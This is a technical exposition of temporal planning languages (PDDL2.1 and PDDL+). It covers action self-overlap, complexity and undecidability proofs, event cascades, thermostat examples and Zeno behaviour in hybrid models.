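The results for dense time appeared in 2020 and again in the 2022 journal version by Gigante and Montanari. All the results in the table are for problems with facts but no numeric fluents, so the jump from the first row to the second comes from the copies alone. Rintanen leaves numbers out because they can make planning undecidable even without time.

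If actions cannot overlap with copies of themselves, a planner only needs to track, for each action, whether it is running and for how long. Gigante and Montanari show that this is enough by translating a planning problem into a *timed automaton*, a machine with finitely many states and a set of clocks that it can reset and test. A problem with N facts and M actions needs N + 5M + 1 clocks, so 20 facts and 10 actions need 71.

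The automaton waits in its main state while time passes. At each happening it goes through a loop that takes no time. It reads which facts are true, chooses which actions to start or end, checks their conditions, durations and gaps, and applies the effects. Before it waits again, it checks the `over all` conditions of every running action. The facts are stored in clocks. A clock one unit ahead of a reference clock stands for "true", and a clock level with it stands for "false". Switching from non-zero separation to ε-separation only requires replacing tests for "greater than 0" with tests for "at least ε", so both gap rules give the same result.

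The automaton has only one set of clocks for each action. If a hundred copies of `recharge` can run at once, it would need a hundred sets. Under non-zero separation, no fixed number of sets is always enough.

### A puzzle hidden in a plan

Gigante and Montanari use a tiling puzzle to prove that planning is undecidable in that case. The player has finitely many kinds of tile and an unlimited supply of each. Rules specify which kinds may go next to each other in a row and which may go directly below which. The task is to fill a rectangle of any width and height, with a given tile in the top left corner and another in the bottom right.

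No program can decide for every set of tiles whether this is possible, because the puzzle can simulate a computer. Each row holds the computer's memory at one step, and the tiles and rules ensure that the row below holds its memory at the next. The final tile appears only if the computation stops. The width is the amount of memory the computation needs, which nobody can know in advance.

Gigante and Montanari turn such a puzzle into a planning problem with one durative action for each kind of tile. All of them last exactly one time unit. To place a tile, the plan starts its action, and the tiles of a row start one after another from left to right. A few facts control the order:

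- The first group records which tile started last. This is the left neighbour of the next tile.
- Another group records which tile ended last. From the second row on, this is the tile directly above the next one.
- The facts `top`, `left` and `bottom` mark the first row, the first column and the end of the construction.
- A flag, called `may-start` here, makes starts and ends take turns.

With six kinds of tile, three facts are enough to record one of them, because three yes-or-no values have eight combinations.

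The plan below fills a rectangle of two columns and three rows with tiles 1 to 6. Its layout follows the example in the paper, with times added.

| Time | Change | Condition on the tile |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | tile 1 starts | it is the required corner tile |
| 0.6 | tile 2 starts | it may stand to the right of 1 |
| 1.2 | tile 1 ends | |
| 1.4 | tile 3 starts | it may stand below 1 |
| 1.6 | tile 2 ends | |
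| 1.8 | tile 4 starts | it may stand below 2 and to the right of 3 |
| 2.4 | tile 3 ends | |
| 2.6 | tile 5 starts | it may stand below 3 |
| 2.8 | tile 4 ends | |
| 3.0 | tile 6 starts | it may stand below 4 and to the right of 5 |
| 3.6 | tile 5 ends | |
| 3.8 | the closing action starts | |
| 4.0 | tile 6 ends | |
| 4.8 | the closing action ends | the tile that ended last is the required final tile |

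While `top` is true, tiles can start without waiting for anything to end. The first row therefore contains every tile that starts before tile 1 ends, and the planner sets the row's width by choosing how many of these tiles to start.

When tile 1 ends, it makes `top` false, and from then on the `may-start` flag forces starts and ends to alternate. A start needs the flag to be true and makes it false, while an end needs it to be false and makes it true. Each tile that ends is therefore replaced by exactly one tile in the row below, so the new row is as wide as the old one.

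The first tile of each row has no left neighbour, so it must also be recognisable. If `left` was true when a tile started, the end of that tile makes `left` true again. The next tile to start is then the first one of the next row.

To finish, the plan starts a closing action, which requires `left` and makes `bottom` true. No further tile can start, the tiles already running end, and the closing action ends one unit after it began. Its end requires the last tile to be the right one and achieves the goal. A valid plan therefore exists if and only if the puzzle has a solution.

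The small example uses each tile once, so no action overlaps with a copy of itself. But in a row of 1,000 tiles made from only six kinds, at least one kind appears 167 times or more, and all the copies of its action run at the same time.

The running copies work as a memory. Each copy stores one tile, and because all actions last equally long, the copies end in the order in which they started. The plan can therefore read each row back one time unit after storing it and use it to check the next row. The facts of the problem record only a few tiles, however wide the row is. With dense time and no minimum gap, any number of copies can start within one time unit, so a plan can carry out any computation, however much memory it needs.

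No machine could execute such a plan for a wide rectangle. If one time unit is a second, 1,000 columns need conflicting actions about half a millisecond apart, and a billion columns need them about half a nanosecond apart. Although the problem is undecidable, a planner can in principle find a plan whenever one exists by trying all plans in turn. But no planner can detect every case in which no plan exists.

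### How many copies fit under ε-separation

A fixed minimum gap limits how many items can be on the belt at once. If Dmax is the longest duration of any action and copies of an action must start at least ε apart, about Dmax/ε copies can run at once. With a duration of 10 hours and ε = 0.01 hours, the limit is 1,000 copies, or 1,001 if touching endpoints count.

Gigante and Montanari use this limit to remove self-overlap. They replace every action with Dmax/ε copies that differ only in name. The new problem has a plan without self-overlap exactly when the old one has a plan with it, and the method with clocks can solve the new problem.

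The new problem can be exponentially larger, which explains the higher complexity. Writing ε = 0.000001 takes only four more digits than writing 0.01, but it raises the limit on overlapping copies of a 10-hour action from 1,000 to 10 million. The argument also holds only if every action has a maximum duration.

The proof that exponential memory is sometimes necessary reuses the tile puzzle with a maximum width n. It sets ε to 1/(2n − 2) so that rows of up to n tiles fit, but this value appears to be slightly too large. In the two-column example, tile 3 runs from 1.4 to 2.4, and during that time tile 2 ends and tile 4 starts. This leaves three gaps in one time unit, so ε can be at most 1/3, while the formula gives 1/2. In general, a row of n tiles needs 2n − 1 gaps, and setting ε to 1/(2n − 1) repairs the argument without changing its conclusion.

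The limit of Dmax/ε also assumes that the start of an action conflicts with itself. The start of the repaired recharge action does, because it needs a fact that it deletes. The start of the first version has no conditions or effects, so it does not conflict with itself. For that version, ε does not limit the number of copies, and the complexity result does not rule out free energy.

### Rintanen's results for discrete time

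Rintanen had found the effect of self-overlap earlier, for a model in which time advances in whole steps. Classical planning with n facts has at most 2ⁿ states, and a shortest plan never visits the same state twice. In Rintanen's general temporal language, conditions can also refer to what was true at particular past moments, even exponentially far back, so two situations with the same facts may differ in their history.

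A short problem description can lead to a very long plan. In one example, the values of a single fact B spell out the binary numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, one digit per time step. Each digit depends on the digit in the same position of the previous number and on a carry. With 8-digit numbers, the sequence has 256 numbers and lasts 2,048 steps. With 64-digit numbers, it has 2⁶⁴ numbers, but the description is hardly longer because only the number 8 has to change to 64.

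The EXPSPACE-completeness proof uses the same layout. The tape of a computer with exponentially much memory runs along the time line, one cell per step, so each cell's previous content is one tape length earlier. Rintanen sketches how to adapt this to PDDL2.1 actions that overlap with themselves. Gigante and Montanari's puzzle works similarly, but dense time lets them compress a row of any width into the same time unit.

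Rintanen also identified the restriction that makes planning easier. If no action overlaps with itself, and every action has a constant duration, a planner needs only one counter per action. The counter is −1 while the action is idle. Starting a 10-step action sets it to 10, and special actions that let time pass reduce it by 1, 2, 4, 8 or more, but never past the end of a running action. This translates the temporal problem into a classical planning problem of moderate size. With self-overlap, the translation would need exponentially many counters.

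These results carry over to dense time with a known ε and constant durations, because the modeller can rescale time into whole steps. Gigante and Montanari added results for durations that the planner can choose from a range, and for problems without a known ε.

### What a ban would gain

The strongest practical argument for forbidding self-overlap is that planners can then recognise unsolvable problems. Wang and Abdulaziz include the ban in their definition of a valid plan because of the complexity results, and Panjkovic and colleagues adopt it to keep the problem decidable. In *Deciding Unsolvability in Temporal Planning Under Action Non-Self-Overlapping*, Panjkovic, Micheli and Cimatti (2022) tested two planning methods that rely on the ban, and both did far better than other planners on unsolvable benchmark problems.

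The ban also seems to do little harm in practice. Rintanen looked through the temporal problems in research papers and planning competitions and found none that needed an action to overlap with itself. This evidence is almost twenty years old, and benchmark designers tend to write problems that existing planners can solve. It shows that the research literature could do without self-overlap, but it is weaker evidence about factories or supply chains.

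The ban sometimes removes plans that the modeller did not intend. In an example by Panjkovic and colleagues, a `Process` action switches on an industrial process, and a `Work` action needs the process to be on throughout and adds 1 to a counter at its end. The goal is to complete two steps of work. A component heats up during each step and has to cool down before the next, but the planning model does not include temperature. If self-overlap were allowed, a planner could start the two `Work` actions a moment apart and complete both steps in little more than the time of one. The ban forces them to run in sequence. Panjkovic and colleagues check the plan against a separate model of the machine, which supplies the cooling time.

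### What a ban would cost

Forbidding self-overlap can also exclude plans that work in reality. Suppose a factory has three identical presses, and each makes a part in 10 minutes. The shortest model of them uses a number, `free-presses`, that starts at 3. An action `press-part` requires this number to be at least 1 and subtracts 1 at its start. At its end, it adds 1 back and produces one finished part. If three copies can run at once, 12 parts take slightly more than 40 minutes.

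With the ban, only one copy of `press-part` can run at a time, because the action has no parameters and all its copies are the same ground action. Two presses stand idle, and 12 parts take slightly more than 120 minutes. If the parts are due in an hour, the planner reports that the problem has no solution, although the factory could easily deliver them and the model has no obvious error.

The modeller can avoid this by naming the presses. If `press-part` has a parameter for the press, there are three ground actions, and they can overlap. Gigante and Montanari use the same method in their proof, but with Dmax/ε copies of each action instead of three. The number of presses is usually known, so the ban mostly requires the modeller to write it down.

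Overlapping copies of an action are harder to name when no machine distinguishes them. For example, a hospital may order the same medicine every 24 hours from a supplier who needs 72 hours to deliver it. Several identical orders are under way at once, so the modeller has to invent numbered order slots as objects. Three slots are enough if touching endpoints do not count as overlap, since the fourth order goes out just as the first delivery arrives. Under the closed definition, where touching endpoints do count, the modeller needs a fourth slot or a small delay.

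In both cases, the modeller has to choose the number of objects before planning. With too few objects, the planner misses valid plans, but more objects add ground actions to the search. Interchangeable objects also create many versions of the same plan. The 12 parts take four rounds of three, and the planner can assign the presses in 6 ways in each round. This gives 6⁴ = 1,296 plans that differ only in which press makes which part. A planner that does not detect this equivalence may examine many of them.

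### What the ban leaves open

A ban on self-overlap applies only to copies of an action with the same parameters, so two rovers can still use a single charger at the same time if the model leaves out the charger. A crane can also still lift every crate in the yard at once, because lifting crate 1 and lifting crate 2 are different ground actions.

Even an irrelevant parameter can reopen the loophole. If the modeller adds a parameter to the first recharge action for the operator who supervises the charging, and the site has 20 operators, then 20 charges of the same rover can run at once. The rover gains 100 units in 10 hours instead of 5 units. The fact `charger-free` prevents this in every version of the language, whether or not that version allows self-overlap.

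A planning language can let modellers declare for each problem whether actions may overlap with themselves. *Problem Representation*, a page in the documentation of the Unified Planning software library, lists self-overlap as an optional feature of temporal problems. A planner that does not support the feature can then reject the problem. PDDL2.1 has similar flags for features such as numeric fluents, but none for self-overlap, so a PDDL file does not show whether its author intended self-overlap or forgot to prevent it.

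## Chains of events at a single instant

The loopholes so far involve actions, whose times the planner chooses. In PDDL+, loopholes can also come from events, which happen automatically when their conditions become true. The effects of one event can make the condition of another true at the same instant, producing a chain called an *event cascade*. A cascade may be harmless, as when a blown fuse stops a pump and the stopped pump sets off an alarm, but it may also contain infinitely many events at a single instant.

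### How the language forces events to happen at once

Fox and Long define the meaning of PDDL+ by translating each model into a *hybrid automaton*, a finite-state machine with continuous variables. Each state of the machine, called a *mode*, is one combination of true facts. Within a mode, the active processes determine how fast the numeric fluents change. Actions and events are jumps between modes, and a jump can have a condition on the fluents' values.

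An ordinary hybrid automaton may jump when the condition of a jump holds, but it does not have to. That suits actions but not events, so Fox and Long add a clock for *time-slip*, the time that passes while an event is overdue:

```
in every mode:                        slip = 0
while some event's condition is true: slip grows at rate 1
```

Both lines can hold only if no time passes while an event is due. When the vehicle in the earlier example reaches speed 100 with an acceleration of 1, any further delay would raise the slip above zero, so the automaton has to leave the mode immediately. Every action's jump also requires that no event's condition is true, so the automaton can leave only by the explosion.

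Simply forbidding any mode from lasting while an event's condition is true, without using a clock, fails because the automaton is still in the old mode at the moment of the jump. The event would need its condition to be true at the same moment that the mode requires it to be false.

The clock works well for a condition such as "speed at least 100", which becomes true at a definite moment and stays true. If the event instead requires a speed strictly greater than 100, the automaton gets stuck when the speed reaches 100. The event cannot occur yet, and time cannot pass either, because any delay, however short, would take the speed above 100.

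If the vehicle is accelerating, a condition such as "speed equal to 100" has the opposite problem, because it is true only for a moment. The definition checks the clock inside each stretch of time but not at its end points. A run of the automaton can therefore have one stretch that ends at speed 100 and another that starts there, without the event ever occurring. Fox and Long clearly intended such events to be compulsory. Modellers can avoid both problems by writing "at least" or "at most".

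*A Logical Semantics for PDDL+* (2021) translates the language into the situation calculus, a logic of actions and the situations that result from them, without using an automaton. Events become *natural actions*, Raymond Reiter's term for actions that occur spontaneously. Reiter defined them for theories in which several actions can happen at once, so the translation needs its own definition of an executable sequence.

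### An action and an event at the same moment

*PDDL+*, an early description of the language by Fox and Long, considers what happens when an action and an event could occur at the same instant. Suppose a process raises x, and an event occurs when x reaches y. An action that requires x to be less than y never coincides with the event. Fox and Long regard an action that requires x to have one exact value as ill-defined, because no executor can time it perfectly. An action that requires x to be greater than y/2 could coincide with the event, and the plan is then valid only if both orders lead to the same state.

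The later automaton always applies the event before the action. The action must be possible in the state the event leaves behind, even if the other order would give a different result. A plan to brake exactly when the engine is due to explode is invalid, because braking requires a running engine.

### Several states at one time point

If events take no time but happen in order, a single moment needs more than one state. *Superdense time* is a model of time that allows this. Percassi, Scala and Vallati's *A Practical Approach to Discretised PDDL+ Problems by Translation to Numeric Planning* (2023) represents a time point as a pair (t, n), where t is the clock time and n counts the steps at that time. Clock time determines the order of two points, and the step number breaks ties.

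One example has a fluent x and three events. The first sets x to 1 if it is 0, the second sets it to 2 if it is 1, and the third sets it to 3 if it is 2. If x becomes 0 at time 5, it has the values 0, 1, 2 and 3 at the points (5, 0), (5, 1), (5, 2) and (5, 3), all of which have clock time 5.

States that last no time can still have consequences. Suppose a tank contains 8 units and overflows at 10, and a plan schedules two actions at the same instant: `fill`, which adds 5 units, and `drain`, which removes 5. The actions do not conflict under PDDL2.1's rules, because they only add to or subtract from the level. If `drain` is applied first, the level drops from 8 to 3 and returns to 8. If `fill` is applied first, the level is 13 for zero time, and the overflow event has to occur before `drain` can.

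Fox and Long require a plan to work for every order of its simultaneous actions. They add that checking one order is enough when the actions do not conflict, but the tank example shows that this is false when events can occur between the actions. VAL, as Howey and colleagues describe it, applies all simultaneous actions together and checks for events only afterwards, so it finds no overflow. Under the definition that Micheli and colleagues use, the actions take effect in the order the plan lists them, and events can follow each one. A planner can therefore prevent the flood by listing `drain` first.

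### Where a cascade ends

A cascade ends in a state where no event's condition is true. Micheli and colleagues call this state the *event completion* of the state where the cascade began. Time can then pass again, and the next action can take place.

Some cascades never reach a state in which no event is triggered. In Fox and Long's automaton, time then cannot pass and no further action can occur, so a plan with any later action is invalid. If no action follows, the plan's validity depends on how the definition handles the end of a plan.

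According to the printed definition, a plan achieves its goal if the goal holds at the end of every possible run that contains the plan's actions. A run may stop before pending events have occurred, or continue for any length of time after the last action. Suppose the goal is to have hot coffee. A plan that only heats the coffee at time 1 fails, because the coffee goes cold in a long enough run. Now suppose the model also has a faulty lamp whose two events switch it on and off forever at a single instant. If the plan also triggers the lamp at time 1.1, while the coffee is still hot, no run can continue past 1.1. The coffee is then hot at the end of every run, so the plan achieves its goal.

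Percassi and colleagues close this loophole by giving every plan an explicit end time and requiring that no event's condition be true in the last state. The plan with the lamp is then invalid, and the plan that only heats the coffee is valid if it ends soon enough.

### A computation that takes no time

Fox and Long use cascades to prove that no program can check every PDDL+ plan correctly. Their proof turns the events into a *register machine*, a simple computer with a finite program and a few registers that each hold a whole number of any size. The program can add 1 to a register, test whether a register is zero and subtract 1 if it is not, or halt. Register machines can compute anything an ordinary computer can.

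The following program puts 2 into register A and then moves it to register B:

```
0: add 1 to A, go to 1
1: add 1 to A, go to 2
2: if A is 0, go to 4; otherwise subtract 1 from A, go to 3
3: add 1 to B, go to 2
4: halt
```

Each instruction becomes an event, and a fact such as `in-2` records which instruction is next. In Fox and Long's encoding, with names changed, instruction 2 looks like this:

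```
(:event do-2
 :parameters ()
 :precondition (in-2)
 :effect (and (not (in-2))
              (when (= (a) 0) (in-4))
              (when (> (a) 0) (and (decrease (a) 1) (in-3)))))
```

A `when` effect applies only if its condition was true just before the event. The model has one action, `start`, which adds the fact `started`. The event `begin` replaces this fact with `in-0`, and the machine runs from there. If `start` occurs at time 1 in the plan, the states are as follows.

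| Time point | What has just happened | Next instruction | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | the action `start` | none yet | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 2) | `begin` | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 3) | `do-0` | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 4) | `do-1` | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| (1, 5) | `do-2` | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 6) | `do-3` | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 7) | `do-2` | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 8) | `do-3` | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| (1, 9) | `do-2` | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| (1, 10) | `do-4` | halted | 0 | 2 |

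The goal is the fact `halted`, so the plan with this single action is valid. If instruction 3 added 1 to A instead of B, A would alternate between 1 and 2 forever, and the same plan would be invalid. In general, the plan is valid if and only if the program halts. No algorithm can decide this for every program, so none can decide the validity of every PDDL+ plan. This problem does not arise in PDDL2.1, because the plan lists every change and a validator only has to go through the list.

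The printed proof needs repairs. Its plan consists of the event that begins the execution, but plans can contain only actions, so the plan should list `start` instead. The goal also has to be checked after the cascade has ended. Otherwise the definition would include the run that stops immediately after `start`, and the goal would fail for every program.

The events in the proof also break a rule from the same paper, which requires every event to have at least one numeric precondition. Adding `(>= (a) 0)` to each event satisfies the rule without changing the model's behaviour, because registers start at 0 and never become negative. The rule may be meant to tie events to quantities that change continuously, but as written it does not require this.

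Even a stricter rule would not remove the difficulty entirely. Suppose each instruction waits until a clock reaches 1 and then resets it to 0. Every event then depends on continuous change, and the events happen one time unit apart, so there is no cascade. If the goal is that the program has not halted, and this must remain true for as long as time continues, the plan is valid exactly if the program never halts. Checking plans becomes possible if they also have a fixed end time and the events do not crowd together at ever shorter intervals.

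The proof depends on plans leaving out their events, and Fox and Long give two reasons why this is not an artificial choice. A planner may use an approximation that is good enough to schedule the actions but not to calculate exactly when each event occurs. It may also be able to establish that some background events cannot affect the plan, in which case requiring the planner to list them would be unreasonable.

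### A thermostat with one threshold

Endless cascades do not require an elaborate model. This thermostat is meant to keep a room at 20 degrees:

```
(:event switch-off
 :parameters ()
 :precondition (and (heater-on) (>= (temp) 20))
 :effect (not (heater-on)))

(:event switch-on
 :parameters ()
 :precondition (and (not (heater-on)) (<= (temp) 20))
 :effect (heater-on))
```

Suppose the room warms by 2 degrees an hour with the heater on and cools by 1 degree an hour with it off. It starts at 18 degrees with the heater on, so after one hour it reaches 20 degrees and the heater switches off. The temperature is still 20, so the condition of `switch-on` is now true and the heater switches on again. That makes the condition of `switch-off` true, and the two events keep alternating. The automaton never gets past hour 1, and any plan that allows the room to reach 20 degrees and contains a later action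 is invalid.

Making one of the inequalities strict does not help. If `switch-on` requires a temperature below 20, the heater switches off at 20 and stays off for that instant. But after any delay, however short, the room would be below 20 and `switch-on` would already be overdue. The event that requires a speed greater than 100 has the same problem.

### VAL's rule for repeated events

VAL uses a different definition, which Howey and colleagues explain in words. An event occurs when its condition changes from false to true, and it cannot occur again until its condition has been false "at an intermediate time". They note that the same event therefore cannot occur twice at one time point, even if its condition was false in a state in between. Since the model has finitely many ground events, every cascade at a single instant is finite.

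At hour 1, VAL's rule allows `switch-off` and then `switch-on`. The heater is now on, the temperature is 20, and the condition of `switch-off` is true again. The condition was false while the heater was off, but no time passed in that state, so `switch-off` cannot occur again. The cascade ends, time passes and the room gets warmer. The heater stays on and the temperature stays above 20, so the condition of `switch-off` never becomes false and the event never occurs again.

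The room reaches 30 degrees at hour 6 and continues to warm unless an action or another process intervenes. The thermostat should prevent this but has no effect, so if the goal is a room at 30 degrees, a plan that just waits is valid. If the room instead starts warm with the heater off, the heater switches on and off again when the room has cooled to 20 degrees, and then stays off.

The rule also affects the beginning of a plan. A condition that is true in the initial state has not changed from false to true, so the event does not occur. If the room starts at 25 degrees with the heater on, VAL leaves the heater on, while Fox and Long's automaton switches it off immediately.

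Some models work only with VAL's rule. Howey and colleagues have their own thermostat model, in which an event called `too-hot` occurs when the temperature exceeds 15 and makes the heating rate start to fall. The event does not change the temperature, so its condition is still true afterwards. Under VAL's rule it occurs once each time the temperature rises past 15, but in the automaton it would occur repeatedly at the same instant. The same is true of their event for a tank that has run dry, whose condition is that the volume is at most zero. The early Fox and Long paper has a similar event, which stops a rover's battery from charging when the rover is not in the sun. The event does not return the rover to the sun, so it remains applicable, even though that paper requires an applicable event to be the next thing that happens.

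### Two thresholds

The usual repair for the thermostat is to separate the two temperatures, so that the heater switches off at 21 degrees or more and on at 19 degrees or less. Starting at 18 degrees, the room reaches 21 after an hour and a half. The heater switches off, and the condition of `switch-on` is false because 21 is above 19. The room cools to 19 degrees by hour 3.5, warms to 21 by hour 4.5, and repeats this cycle every three hours. Only one event occurs at a time, and the automaton and VAL's rule give the same result.

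The thermostat in *CASP Solutions for Planning in Hybrid Domains* (Balduccini, Magazzeni and colleagues, 2017) also has two thresholds. The hybrid automaton may switch the heater on below 19 degrees and off above 21, and must do so before the room gets colder than 18 or warmer than 22. This allows some flexibility in the exact moment of switching and avoids the trouble with strict inequalities.

In the PDDL+ version of the same model, switching is an action, so the planner can choose not to do it. The 18-degree limit becomes a condition of the cooling process. As printed, the rate of this process has a stray minus sign, which makes the room warm up while the heater is off. With the sign corrected, the room cools to 18 degrees and the process stops, so the room stays at 18 without heating, whereas the automaton would have forced the heater on.

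### When the order of events matters

Several events can become due at the same instant. Suppose two circuit breakers each trip when the load on a line reaches 100, and each removes 60 from the load. Whichever trips first reduces the load to 40, so the other stays closed. The model does not determine which part of the building loses power.

Fox and Long say that two events *commute* if, in every state where both can occur, they can occur in either order and lead to the same state. They limit PDDL+ to models in which all such pairs commute. In such models, either every order of events in a cascade ends in the same state after the same number of events, or no order ends. A validator therefore needs to follow only one order.

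Checking the condition exactly may require going through every state of the model. An easier test is to apply the rules for conflicting actions to each pair of events, since events that do not conflict always commute. The breakers fail this test because each reads the load that the other changes. The test also rejects some harmless pairs. If two smoke detectors both set the fluent `alarm-level` to 1, the assignments conflict under PDDL2.1's rules, but their order does not affect the result.

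VAL applies the easier test. All events that become due together form one happening, and the plan is invalid if any two of them conflict. Events in successive happenings at the same instant are allowed to conflict, because the earlier ones cause the later ones. Howey and colleagues concede that this is not entirely intuitive.

Fox and Long also mention that non-commuting events could represent chance, such as a coin landing on heads or tails. Their definition would require a plan to reach the goal in every run, whichever way the coin lands. A tool that follows only one order could accept a plan that works only if the coin lands on heads. In the breaker example, the modeller can avoid the ambiguity by making the second breaker trip at 105 instead of 100.

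### Restrictions on cascades

To avoid undecidability, Fox and Long suggest using models without cascades and with only certain kinds of continuous change, which they consider realistic enough for practical use and easy for a validator to simulate. Banning cascades excludes the register machine and the thermostat with one threshold, but it also excludes useful models that always finish.

The translation from PDDL2.1 to PDDL+ by Micheli and colleagues uses a chain of events at each time step. One event clears the flags that keep conflicting actions apart, which enables other events that end the durative actions due to finish. The effects of ending these actions can break the `over all` condition of an action that is still running, in which case another event marks the plan as failed. The chain has at most three kinds of event, and it always ends.

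A milder restriction is that every event must make its own condition false. Percassi and colleagues credit it to Fox, Howey and Long's *Validating plans in the context of processes and exogenous events*. It rules out the rover event that keeps stopping the charging, which the modeller can fix by adding the condition that the battery is charging. But both events of the one-threshold thermostat obey it, so it does not prevent loops of two or more events.

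The restriction also forbids some intended repetition. Suppose an event packs 10 loose items into a crate whenever at least 10 are in stock. After a delivery of 35 items, the event should occur three times, leaving 3 crates and 5 loose items. Its condition is still true after the first and second crates, so the restriction rules out the model. VAL accepts the model but packs only one crate. The remaining 25 items keep the condition true, so the event does not occur again until something else reduces the stock below 10.

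Percassi and colleagues therefore assume that an event happens at most once at each time point. VAL skips a repeated event, but their earlier paper, *Translations from Discretised PDDL+ to Numeric Planning* (Percassi, Scala and Vallati, 2021), treats the repetition as an error. In its translation, a second occurrence within a cascade makes the state inconsistent, and no plan can continue from there. The same happens if two conflicting events become due together. This is safer than skipping the event, because in the thermostat example the plan then fails instead of leaving the heater on.

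| Model | No cascades | Every event ends its own condition | Repeated event is an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rover that keeps stopping its charging | rejected | rejected | rejected |
| Thermostat with one threshold | rejected | accepted | rejected |
| Three crates from one delivery | rejected | rejected | rejected |
| Micheli and colleagues' translation | rejected | accepted | accepted |
| Thermostat with two thresholds | accepted | accepted | accepted |

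Treating repetition as an error gives the best results here and wrongly rejects only the crates model. A more precise test would compare whole states instead of counting events. If a cascade returns to an earlier state, and the order of events does not matter, it will repeat forever. The test would reject the one-threshold thermostat, which returns to its first state after two events. It would accept the crates, because the number of loose items falls from 35 to 25, 15 and 5, so no state repeats. This test never rejects a cascade that would have ended. It misses only endless cascades in which some number keeps taking new values, such as a register that grows without limit. The register-machine proof shows that no test can catch all of these without rejecting some harmless models.

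### Finding cycles before planning

These tests run while a tool simulates a plan, but a modeller would rather rule out endless cascades in advance. One method is to draw an arrow from one event to another if the first event's effects can make part of the second's condition true. If the arrows form no cycle and every event makes its own condition false, all cascades end, because an event can happen again only if an event with an arrow to it has happened again.

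The diagram needs to take numbers into account. Switching the heater off makes part of the condition of `switch-on` true, and switching it on does the same for `switch-off`, so the arrows form a cycle even with two thresholds. To prove that the repaired thermostat is safe, a program has to establish that neither event changes the temperature and that no temperature is both at most 19 and at least 21.

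Recent PDDL+ research appears to offer no dedicated method for this problem, but a similar one arises in the Event Calculus, a related logic for working out what is true after a series of events. *On Zeno-like Behaviors in the Event Calculus with Goal-directed Answer Set Programming* (2026) examines programs that answer questions in this logic by reasoning backwards from the question. To find the result of a continuous change, such a program looks for the event that started it, which may depend on an earlier change, and so on. Because the program does not determine how long each change lasts, it explores infinitely many changes of infinitely short duration and never returns an answer.

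One remedy in the paper is to supply the duration earlier in the reasoning, or a minimum duration if it varies. Another is to search forwards for the next event that ends a change, and to stop when none remain or at a time limit. These methods make the reasoning finish, but they don't show that the model has no endless cascade.

A minimum duration inside the model would also fix the thermostat. If a timer process prevents the heater from switching again within 5 minutes, the heater switches off at 20 degrees and on again 5 minutes later at about 19.9, so a single threshold is enough. Howey and colleagues consider a general version for PDDL+, with a tiny delay between an event becoming due and happening. With a delay of a thousandth of an hour, the original thermostat would switch up to a thousand times an hour, but time would continue to pass. But a planner could fit actions into the delay,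 so the driver could brake after the explosion was due and before it happened.

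## Infinitely many events in a finite time (Zeno behaviour)

The thermostat with one threshold fails because its two events alternate endlessly at a single instant. Infinitely many events can also occur while time passes, if the delays between them shrink fast enough to add up to a finite total. The model then never gets past the moment when that total has elapsed.

*Zeno behaviour* means infinitely many discrete changes within a finite stretch of time. Johansson's lecture notes *Zeno Hybrid Automata* define a run with infinitely many jumps as Zeno if the intervals between the jumps have a finite sum, called the run's *Zeno time*. An endless cascade also meets this definition, because its intervals have length zero. But a run can be Zeno even if every interval is positive, and a check for loops at one instant does not detect such runs.

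Very small gaps between actions do not make a plan Zeno. Collecting a million coins by the light of one match takes two million actions about 2.5 microseconds apart, but there is a last action, and time continues after it. A Zeno run has no last change before its Zeno time. The planner's actions can never be Zeno, because Fox and Long define a plan as a finite set of timed actions. This definition does not limit the number of events, because the plan does not list them.

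### The bouncing ball

Howey and colleagues illustrate Zeno behaviour with a ball that loses part of its speed at each bounce. In PDDL+, one process and one event are enough to model it:

```
(:process move
 :parameters ()
 :precondition (moving)
 :effect (and (increase (height) (* #t (velocity)))
              (decrease (velocity) (* #t 10))))

(:event bounce
 :parameters ()
 :precondition (and (moving) (<= (height) 0)
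                    (< (velocity) 0))
 :effect (assign (velocity) (* -0.5 (velocity))))
```

The symbol `#t` marks a rate of change. The height changes at the rate given by the velocity, and gravity lowers the velocity by 10 metres per second every second. When the ball reaches the floor on its way down, the event reverses its direction and halves its speed.

Suppose the ball starts to fall from 5 metres at time 0. It hits the floor after 1 second at 10 m/s and leaves it at 5 m/s. A ball that leaves the floor at speed v returns after 2v/10 seconds, so the next impact comes 1 second later. Each later flight takes half as long as the one before:

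```
time of impact n = 1 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... + 2^(2−n)
                 = 3 − 2^(2−n)
```

| Impact | Time (s) | Speed at impact (m/s) | Time to next impact (s) | Height of next bounce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 1 | 1.25 m |
| 2 | 2 | 5 | 0.5 | 31 cm |
| 3 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.25 | 8 cm |
| 4 | 2.75 | 1.25 | 0.125 | 2 cm |
| 8 | 2.984 | 0.078 | 0.0078 | 0.08 mm |
| 20 | 2.999996 | 0.00002 | 0.000002 | less than the width of an atom |

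Infinitely many impacts occur, all before time 3. After the eighth, the gaps between them are shorter than 0.01 seconds. Johansson derives a general formula for the Zeno time, (1 + c)/(1 − c) × √(2h/g), where the ball falls from height h and keeps a fraction c of its speed at each bounce, and g is the acceleration due to gravity. If the first fall takes 1 second, the Zeno time is 3 seconds for c = 0.5 and 19 seconds for c = 0.9.

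### Time stops at 3 seconds

Fox and Long define a valid plan in terms of *traces*, which are finite sequences of waiting times, actions and events. A trace with n bounces cannot go beyond the time of impact n + 1, because the next bounce is due at that time. Since impact n + 1 always happens before time 3, no trace reaches time 3.

Suppose the same model contains a lamp in another room, and the plan is to switch it on at time 4. No trace contains this action, so the plan is invalid, although the ball has nothing to do with the lamp. A plan that switches the lamp on at time 2.9 is valid, because only five bounces come before it. If the agent can also catch the ball, a planner can make the first plan valid by adding an irrelevant catch at time 2.2.

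The frozen clock can also make bad plans valid, as the endless cascade did in the hot-coffee example. With the ball in the model, no run reaches time 3, so coffee that would go cold at time 5 is still hot at the end of every run. If releasing the ball is an action, a planner can release it just to stop time. Percassi and colleagues' explicit end time prevents this, but it does not make the lamp plan valid.

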